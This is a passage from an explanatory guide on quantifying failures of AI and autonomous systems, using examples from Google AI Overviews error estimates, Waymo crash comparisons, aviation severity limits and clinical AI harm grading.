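*q*₀ × *q*₁/*q*₀ + (1 − *q*₀) × (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀) = *q*₁ + (1 − *q*₁) = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long they play. So an operator who raises the alarm when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if they check the score every hour.

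The score tends to shrink while the failure rate is normal, and after 1,000 normal flags it would be so low that a new fault might take another week to show up. The operator can prevent this by restarting the score at 1 each week, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,040 (20 × 52) keeps the total chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%. If the failure rate doubles, the score then reaches the threshold after about 270 checked flags on average, or four and a half hours of work. The same method would need about 190,000 checks if applied to randomly chosen answers.

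The score can also rise for harmless reasons. Halving the detector's false alarms would raise the share of flags that are real failures to 15.3%, just as doubling the failures would. The total number of flags distinguishes the two cases, because it falls to about 8,300 a week if false alarms halve and rises to about 16,500 if failures double.

Seasonal changes are harder to allow for. The guarantee assumes that each checked flag has the same chance of being a real failure in every normal week, and Pan and colleagues warn that dependence in live data can break such assumptions. During flu season, users may ask more questions about children's doses, and failures may rise even if the model hasn't changed. An operator with a year of records can set *q*₀ at the level of the worst normal weeks instead of the average, which reduces false alarms but slows detection of real faults.

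## Turning rates into counts and comparing them with a baseline

Based on checks of live answers, the pharmacy assistant's estimated failure rate is 1.0 per 10,000 answers, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.2. Multiplying the rate and both ends of its interval by the 730 million questions asked in a year gives 73,000 failures, with an interval of 58,400 to 87,600.

This interval covers only the uncertainty in the rate. The actual count also varies by chance. For the whole service, the expected count is about 1,400 failures a week, and the actual count typically differs from that by about 37, which hardly matters. For a pharmacy chain with 50,000 questions a day, the expected count is 5 failures a day, but the actual count will be between 1 and 10 on about 98% of days.

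Outsiders often have to guess the exposure as well. Someone who knew only that the assistant answers between 10 and 20 million questions a week could multiply the low failure rate by 10 million and the high rate by 20 million, giving a range of 800 to 2,400 failures a week.

### Events, people affected and people harmed

The number of failures can differ greatly from the number of people affected. Suppose 14 million people each ask the assistant one question a week. If failures occur at random, the year's 73,000 failures reach almost 73,000 people, because very few people get two. But if they all come from people who ask about the same prescription every week and get the same wrong answer, they reach only about 1,400 people, 52 times each. One wrong answer to a pharmacist can also affect dozens of patients.

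Fewer people are harmed than get a wrong answer. If 73,000 people get a wrong answer, 10% of them act on it, and 1% of those who act are injured as a result, 73 people are injured. An operator can usually measure how many people get a wrong answer, but has to estimate the two percentages from follow-up calls or medical records.

People easily confuse these counts. In September 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo announced that its cars had had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) repeated this correctly, but the news story it linked to had "841 injuries" in its web address. One crash can injure several people, but the federal crash reports that Waymo uses record only the worst injury in each crash, so nobody can work out the number of injured people from them.

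### Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini models, above the ordinary results of many searches. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, an April 2026 New York Times article also run by the Miami Herald, turned a measured error rate into a count. At the newspaper's request, the AI start-up Oumi tested the overviews on 4,326 factual questions. They were correct 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the article concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

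The 9% error rate applies to overviews, and many searches don't show one. The full calculation is

wrong overviews = searches × share of searches with an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews a year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| 100% | 9% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
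| 13.7% | 9% | 62 billion | 7 million |

TechSpot published the total in the first row, which is correct only if every search shows an overview. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives the total in the third row, which is based on the assumption that half of searches show one. That assumption accounts for most of the gap between the two totals, and rounding 9% up to 10% accounts for the rest.

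The share in the last row comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location in March and April 2026 and found overviews on 13.7% of them. Trending queries aren't a random sample of searches, so the total is still uncertain. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, so the true share depends heavily on what fraction of Google searches are questions.

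Sampling error matters much less. With 4,326 graded answers, the 95% interval for the error rate would be 8.1% to 9.9%, so the total could be about a tenth higher or lower. Oumi couldn't assess every overview, so the real interval is somewhat wider.

#### Whether the questions resemble real searches

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI built to test whether models know facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which made the set unusually hard. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, found 119 questions in the benchmark about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Overviews may well do better than 91% on everyday lookups.

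They may do worse on other searches. SimpleQA has no questions whose answers change over time, and none that need a long answer, such as advice about a symptom. It therefore can't measure errors about recent news, such as the newspaper's opening example, an overview that denied the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because the benchmark contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Wrong answers in the benchmark could explain only some of the measured errors. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty, so even if each of these caused Oumi to mark a correct overview as wrong, the true error rate would still be about 6%.

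Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected version. That answers the complaint that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, but not the complaint that it doesn't represent real searches. Google made its version by filtering the same questions and keeping the 1,000 hardest, and it intended the test for models working without a search engine. Google's figure of 28% wrong answers for Gemini 3 also describes the model without search, so multiplying it by the number of overviews would be a mistake. Google could resolve the dispute by grading overviews on a random sample of real searches.

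Oumi's method may also have included overviews that few users see, because its software retried a search several times when no overview appeared. Google says it shows overviews when it has high confidence in their quality, so the retries may have picked up some that Google usually doesn't show.

#### What counts as wrong, and compared with what

The definition of failure affects the total as much as the share of searches does. Oumi found that only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. If the other 61% count as failures, the total rises from 225 billion a year to about 1.5 trillion, assuming overviews appear on half of searches. This standard is strict, because an overview fails if even one sentence is unsupported. Xu and colleagues found 11% of individual claims unsupported, compared with Oumi's 33%. However, they used different queries and checked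 claims against whole web pages, whereas Oumi used only the passages that the overviews linked to.

These totals don't measure harm. One wrong answer in the test gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum. Errors about health matter more, and overviews may be especially common in health searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that overviews appeared on 84% of baby-care and pregnancy searches. It also reports that users click on a cited source in only about 1% of visits, so few will catch an error that way. A count of errors in health searches would be more useful to a health regulator than a total for all searches.

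An average per person is easier to picture than a total. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts the number of monthly AI Overviews users at 2.5 billion. If Google shows 225 billion wrong overviews a year, that is an average of about 90 per user, or between one and two a week.

The analysis also has no baseline. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that ordinary web pages contain errors too, and that nobody tested whether users would have found better answers without the overviews. The data do allow a comparison with the earlier version, Gemini 2. If half of searches show an overview, the improvement from 85% to 91% means 150 billion fewer wrong overviews a year.

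### Rates, counts and growing use

Waymo argues on its safety page that people should judge it by crashes per mile instead of total crashes. Its fleet is growing, so total crashes can rise even while crashes per mile fall.

A rate can also mislead if the failures and the exposure don't cover the same use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided driverless-car incidents by miles driven. The monthly count was almost flat and the rate fell slightly, though neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The paper warns that the incidents came from several jurisdictions, while the miles came only from California.

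Rates are the right measure for comparing two fleets, or one fleet in different years, but ambulance crews, hospitals and investigators have to deal with every crash, however many miles the fleet has driven. *From the road*, a Waymo update of March 2026, reported that the fleet drove over 4 million miles a week. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is about 2.7 injury crashes a week, and a fleet ten times the size would have 27 at the same rate. More crashes also mean more work for researchers. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), relied on people reading and classifying written crash reports, and its abstract calls this method "unsustainable" as the number of incidents grows.

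In the 1990s, US airlines had 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, a low rate that had barely changed in two decades. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) warned that the number of accidents would grow with traffic unless the rate fell. It cited a Boeing projection that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week. The commission therefore recommended cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

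GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, estimated that growth in US commercial aviation could raise fatal accidents from 6 a year to 9 by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same. Keeping the number at 6 would have required the rate to fall by a third, and meeting the commission's goal of an 80% reduction would have brought the number down to about 2. In October 2007, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that fatal crashes had instead fallen by 65% in a decade, short of the 80% goal.

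An AI operator can set a target in the same way:

target failure rate = acceptable number of failures ÷ expected exposure

If a regulator will accept no more than 73 serious failures a year from the pharmacy assistant, the serious failure rate can be at most 1 in 10 million at today's volume. If use doubles, the maximum rate falls to 1 in 20 million.

This formula treats all new use as additional risk, but the system often replaces people who were already making mistakes. A growing fleet of driverless taxis can have more crashes each year while the city as a whole has fewer. Showing this requires a net count.

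### Waymo's net count

A net count compares the failures that happened with those that the baseline would have produced over the same exposure:

failures avoided = (baseline rate − system's rate) × exposure

Waymo publishes this comparison for its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, including the rates, the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage reduction gives the number expected from human drivers. For serious injuries, that is 55 ÷ 0.948, or about 58.

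| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 841 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 55 |

An earlier version of Waymo's page reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes but only 544 avoided, which implies about 120 observed. By June 2026 both totals had grown by roughly half. Someone who looked at only one total would see 60 more observed crashes or almost 300 more avoided ones, although the percentage reduction hadn't changed.

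The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The effect is still large, because a count of three would be very unlikely at the human rate. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and lists the case as unknown without one. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the estimate would fall from 95% to 90%.

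The results for single cities are much weaker. The last column below treats the human rate as exact.

| City | Expected serious crashes | Observed | Published reduction | Low end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 33 | 2 | 94% | 78% |
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | 100% | 63% |
| Phoenix | 9.5 | 1 | 90% | 41% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 100% | No reduction |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 100% | No reduction |

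The 100% reduction in serious crashes published for Atlanta is little evidence of safety, because human drivers covering the same distance would have had a 15% chance of having none.

The number of crashes avoided also depends on what passengers would have done without Waymo. The estimate of 841 assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven all of those miles, but some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. If Waymo replaced human driving on only half of its miles, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to 512, and the number avoided from 841 to 329. Waymo says it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. By the calculation used here, injury crashes fall overall if at least 18% of Waymo's miles replace miles driven by average human drivers.

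### How the human benchmark affects the result

#### What counts as a crash

Driverless-car companies have had to report contacts that cause only a scratch, while most human crash data come from police reports. IIHS therefore kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers started with 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The main comparison in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a driver over about 50 million miles. Much of the drop from 736 to 64 comes from leaving out minor crashes, other companies and cars with a safety driver.

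IIHS found a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers' overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. The interval for the first figure, based on 64 crashes, is roughly 59% to 75%. The study is useful support for Waymo's own results because the company didn't conduct it, though it covers much less driving.

The choice of crash definition can change how a city compares with others. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and suggests that the difference may come from inconsistencies in which crashes are reportable. On Waymo's injury measure, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities covered, at 90%. Injury crashes are less affected by this problem because people agree more readily on whether someone was hurt than on whether a dent should be reported to the police.

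The rate and the baseline should also use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make any driverless fleet counted this way look almost twice as dangerous as it is compared with human drivers.

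#### Crashes that nobody reports

The US road-safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77. The reduction would then be 74% instead of 82%, and the number of crashes avoided would drop from 841 to about 510.

Some correction is clearly justified, because Waymo has to report every injury crash it knows of and its cars' sensors record collisions. However, the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Its figures for airbags and serious injuries include no correction, so they probably understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

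#### Where the cars drive

Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in its Phoenix benchmark. If Waymo's San Francisco driving were compared with the Phoenix benchmark, the calculated reduction in injury crashes would be 66% instead of 90%. To avoid such mismatches, Waymo uses human crashes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives most weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

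Crash rates are higher late at night, but the weighting can't adjust for this because Waymo has no data on how many miles people drive at each hour. The results also don't show how the cars would do in Boston or Minneapolis, because none of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

#### Which human drivers

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog called it a "way too low" bar in a headline. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody does. Both the criticism and the reply are fair, because a comparison with average drivers shows whether replacing them reduces crashes, but not whether the cars are as safe as they should be.

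Drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average just to match Waymo, so only a very strict baseline would reverse the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results of one comparison, which uses insurance claims over 25.3 million miles.

| Baseline | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
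|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Newest human-driven cars | 86% | 90% |

These figures imply that the newest cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average. That difference is meaningful but much smaller than Waymo's. Professional drivers would be another natural baseline for a taxi service. Waymo says there are no public data for them across a wide range of outcomes, although a 2024 study compared its crash rate in San Francisco with that of Uber drivers.

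#### Whose fault the crashes were

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The IIHS study's results are consistent with this. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

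Counting every crash is still better for a comparison, because it avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes that a driverless car provokes by braking or stopping unexpectedly. An engineer looking for faults in the software would want a separate count of the crashes the car could have prevented.

#### Companies that publish no mileage

Without mileage, nobody can calculate a rate or a net count, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. If crashes at junctions fall by more than other crashes, they become a smaller share of the total. This method can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether a fleet is safer overall, because halving or doubling every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

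#### Harm without a crash

*Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) argues that a ride can go badly wrong even if the car hits nothing. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish between preventing crashes and protecting the people a ride affects. Crash data also miss most of the disruption when many cars stop at once. An operator who claims that a taxi service is safe, and not just that it has few crashes, therefore needs to define and count these other failures too.

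### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it groups fatal crashes with serious injuries because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. All the fatal crashes in its comparison must therefore be among the three serious ones, unless a case is still listed as unknown.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have three or four in 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, its record would be about the same as the human average. If none were, the result would favour Waymo, but human drivers would still have a 2% to 5% chance of having none over the same distance. If one was, human drivers would have an 11% to 20% chance of having one or none.

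Even this comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little.

To study deaths, Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results and the large drop in injuries are reasons to expect fewer deaths. But the simulations covered crashes that people had caused, so they couldn't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

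## Stating how severe the failures are

Waymo reports serious crashes separately from other injury crashes. The 3 serious crashes would be hard to notice in a single total of 183. Aviation regulators go further and set a maximum frequency for each level of harm.

### Permitted frequencies in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, sorts *failure conditions* into classes by their effect. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures put the aircraft in, such as the loss of all flight displays.

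| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or passengers in distress and possibly injured | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people other than the flight crew seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
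| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit. Each step up in severity makes the permitted frequency 100 times lower. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure about every 10 million hours.

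The FAA also describes each limit as a count. A catastrophic failure condition should be so rare that nobody expects it to happen even once in the working life of all aircraft of a given type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours, and a condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring.

An AI operator who copied the one-in-a-billion figure without considering volume would be making a much weaker promise. The pharmacy assistant answers 7.3 billion questions in ten years, so one fatal error per billion questions would mean about seven deaths. Matching aviation's 9% would require a rate of about 1 in 80 billion, which is far too low for testing to confirm.

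Because nobody can test such rates directly, the FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. If a manufacturer can't show that several failures are independent, they count as one. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a manufacturer can exclude a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but can't argue this with a probability calculation. A calculated rate of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the condition can occur.

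For the pharmacy assistant, a similar rule would be that no wrong answer from the model can lead to a patient getting a lethal dose unless a separate safeguard also fails. That safeguard could be a simple program that blocks doses outside the label's range, provided that no single fault can make both the model and the program fail.

The FAA also doesn't let manufacturers dilute a risk by averaging it over the whole flight. A failure that matters only during landing has to meet the limit for landings. In the earlier example, the assistant gave children with kidney disease a wrong answer 1 time in 100, but those errors added only 1 in 100,000 to its overall failure rate. A limit that follows the FAA's approach would apply to the 1 in 100 rate.

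### Frequency-consequence curves

Classes are easy to use, but they don't distinguish between failures in the same class. A *frequency-consequence curve* keeps more detail by showing, for each amount of harm *x*, how often harm of at least *x* occurs. Nuclear engineers began using such curves in the 1960s, and industrial regulators often plot them with *x* as the number of deaths in one accident.

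The table below shows a small curve for the two pharmacy assistants introduced at the start. It measures harm as the days of illness one wrong answer causes, and a failure is serious if it causes at least 10 days. The other figures are invented.

| Harm from one wrong answer | System A, failures a year | System B, failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including none | 73,000 | 36,500 |
| At least 1 day | 7,300 | 3,650 |
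| At least 10 days | 73 | 365 |
| At least 100 days | 7 | 20 |
| At least 1,000 days | 0.1 | 2 |

A figure of 0.1 a year means about once in ten years. Subtracting one row from the row above gives the number of failures between those two severity levels, so A has 66 failures a year that cause 10 to 99 days of illness. The two curves cross, so neither system is better at every level of severity.

Which failures do most of the harm depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they become more severe. If failures ten times as harmful are ten times as rare, each level of severity adds roughly the same total harm. If they are less than ten times as rare, the most severe failures cause most of the harm.

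Regulators can also draw a limit on the same chart. A Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites allows an accident that kills at least 10 people at most once every 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 at most once every 10 million years. An accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times as rare, so the guideline treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

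The figures for the worst failures on a curve are usually based on very few events. If an operator has seen no such failures in a year, the 95% upper bound on their frequency is 3 a year, provided the operator would have noticed every one.

### Multiplying probability by average severity

A common shortcut reduces the whole curve to one number. Rabanser and colleagues use it for the safety score of an AI agent:

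safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1.0. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 of 1,000 tasks therefore has the same total weight as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 of 1,000.

| | Share of tasks | Average severity | Product | Safety score |
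|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four low-severity violations | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| One high-severity violation | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The tie is fair only if a high-severity violation is exactly four times as bad as a low-severity one. Most people would want a larger ratio if the low-severity violation is a small billing error and the high-severity one exposes a customer's private data.

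The choice of weights can also change which product ranks higher. If ordinary failures of the pharmacy assistants have a weight of 0.25 and serious ones 1.0, A's yearly total is about 18,300 and B's about 9,400, so B looks twice as good. A ranks higher once a serious failure has more than 126 times the weight of an ordinary one, the break-even ratio calculated earlier. If an operator publishes the count in each class, readers can apply their own weights.

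Rabanser and colleagues credit the formula to a 1981 paper by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. But Kaplan and Garrick argued for keeping the whole curve of probability against severity, because multiplying the two can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average for the same reason. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks would score 0.99 for safety. If it averaged 0.80 on the other three properties, including safety would raise its overall average to about 0.85. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't offset a decline in it.

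They also publish a harm score based on the average severity of the violating tasks alone. This score has a different weakness, because extra low-severity violations improve it. With one high-severity violation and four low-severity ones, the average is 0.4. With five more low-severity ones, it drops to 0.325, although the agent has done nothing better.

### The average harm in the worst cases

*Expected shortfall* is the average harm in a stated worst fraction of cases. Bank regulators use it for trading losses. To calculate it for the worst 0.1% of System A's failures, assume that each failure causes exactly the number of days at the start of its row in the curve. The worst 0.1% is 73 failures a year:

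(66 × 10 + 6.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000) / 73 = about 20 days

For B, the worst 0.1% is 36.5 failures, and the same method gives an expected shortfall of about 109 days. The averages over all failures are 0.12 days for A and 0.29 days for B, so expected shortfall shows a much larger difference between the systems than the averages do.

Expected shortfall depends on whether "cases" means failures or answers. If A's developer eliminated half of its failures, all of them harmless, the worst 0.1% of failures would shrink to 36.5 a year and expected shortfall would rise from 20 days to 30, even though no patient would be worse off. Using the worst 1 in 10 million answers instead avoids this. That is 73 answers a year for either system, which gives an expected shortfall of 20 days for A, before and after the improvement, and 59 days for B.

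An average is unstable when a few cases cause most of the harm. Suppose 999 in 1,000 failures cause a tenth of a day of illness each and the other causes 1,000 days. The true average is 1.1 days. Pharmacists who grade a random sample of 1,000 failures could get a very different average, depending on how many of the severe failures the sample includes.

| Severe cases in the sample | Chance | Average harm in the sample |
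|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.1 days |
| 1 | 37% | 1.1 days |
| 2 | 18% | 2.1 days |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3.1 days or more |

The precision of the average depends on the number of severe cases. Estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 severe cases, which means grading about 96,000 failures, more than System A produces in a year. Expected shortfall depends on the same few cases, so it is no more stable than the average. An operator should publish the number of cases it is based on.

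Reports of low average harm warrant caution. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a physician graded the potential harm of every error in GPT-4's summaries from 0 (none) to 7 (death). *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the results for 100 encounters: 42% of the summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, but the average potential harm was low. A sample of 100 provides little evidence about fatal errors that might occur once in several thousand summaries.

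A count of zero needs the same care. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's paper about its own healthcare agent, reports that advice with a risk of severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%, and calls this "complete elimination of severe harm risk". The evaluation covered 306,965 interactions across several versions of the agent. Even if all of them had involved the final version and none had produced such advice, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 100,000. At two million questions a day, a rate that high would mean about 20 severe failures a day.

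### Building severity classes for an AI service

AI has no equivalent of the aviation table, and Pan and colleagues say the field still needs standard failure types with severity classes. In medicine, the World Health Organization (WHO) sorts harm into none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) cites the WHO definition of severe harm, which is harm that requires a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life, or causes major lasting damage. Severity classes for the pharmacy assistant's failures could use the same five levels.

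| Class | Harm if nobody catches the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A correct dose with a citation to the wrong leaflet |
| Mild | Brief discomfort | A hay fever tablet at slightly more than the label's maximum |
| Moderate | Extra treatment, then full recovery | A missed combination that makes a patient faint |
| Severe | Major treatment or permanent damage | A double dose of a blood thinner that causes serious bleeding |
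| Critical | Death | A tenfold overdose of an opioid |

The order of the classes mostly reflects *reversibility*, or how fully a person can recover. For an agent that handles payments or files, the equivalent is whether anyone can get the money back or restore the data.

The *number of people* affected matters when one output is used many times. Aviation includes this number in its severity classes, so a failure that causes one death can be hazardous, but one that causes two is catastrophic. A pharmacist might copy the assistant's answer into a leaflet for hundreds of patients, so the operator could move a failure up one class if it reaches more than ten people.

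The same wrong answer can fall into a different severity class depending on the patient's *vulnerability*. A dose that would make a healthy adult drowsy may stop a baby breathing. The operator should grade the error for the actual patient, or for the most vulnerable likely patient if it doesn't know who the patient is.

*Time to detection* matters because some harm is treatable only early. A paracetamol overdose often causes few symptoms on the first day, when treatment works best, so a patient may not seek help in time. The FAA has a way to put numbers on delayed detection. Its binding rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024, after accidents and incidents involving faults that nobody had noticed. It covers catastrophic conditions that need two failures, where one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The accompanying guidance limits the chance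 that the hidden fault is present to 1 in 1,000:

chance of a hidden fault ≈ failure rate × time between checks

In the guidance's example, a part fails 4 times per million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has an undetected fault can therefore reach 4 in 1,000, which is too high. Checking every 250 hours would reduce this to 1 in 1,000, which meets the limit. The same calculation applies to the program that blocks dangerous doses. If it silently breaks about once in 1,000 days, the chance of an undetected fault can reach 1 in 1,000 with daily tests and 30 in 1,000 with monthly tests.

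A person who checks the output can reduce the harm, but an operator shouldn't assume that the check will work. The FAA allows a manufacturer to count on the crew only if the crew has the means and the time to notice a problem and act. The manufacturer also has to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. It is safer to grade each of the assistant's errors by the harm it could do if nobody caught it.

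The examples in each class should include omissions, because a detector that looks only for dangerous statements would miss them. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on cases based on real consultations. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

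Wu and colleagues also included a baseline of recommending nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested.

### Graded errors in Nairobi clinics

Few operators have published harm grades from a live service. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a safety problem that the clinician has to acknowledge. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where about half the clinicians had the tool. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, wrote the study.

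Independent physicians graded visit records from 1 to 5, and a grade of 1 or 2 counted as an error by the clinician, not the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

In 1,387 cases, two physicians graded the same record. Their grades were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the part of the visit. Their agreement on whether there was an error, measured by *kappa*, was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

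Given this much disagreement, the study is better evidence of an improvement than of how often errors occur. If physicians misjudge records equally often in both groups, their mistakes shrink the measured difference between the groups. But clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the better grades may reflect better records instead of better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of the follow-up data were missing.

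The tool's own severity signals were informative, but a green signal did not rule out an error. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green.

Penda graded the AI's advice directly only in an audit of 100 random cases, which used an earlier version of the AI. The scale ran from 5 for outstanding to 1 for actively harmful. Reviewers scored 64 outputs at 5, 21 at 4 and 14 at 3, and couldn't assess the last one. With no harmful advice in 99 cases, the upper bound on the rate of harmful advice is about 3%. At that rate, 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits could involve harmful advice.

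### The objection that severity is subjective

Graders can agree closely on potential harm, although critics can fairly argue that a severity grade is an opinion. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) found agreement of 0.84 on potential harm across 64 tasks that two clinicians graded. But in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, which tested models on questions about bone stress injuries, reviewers agreed less about harm than about any other quality of the answers.

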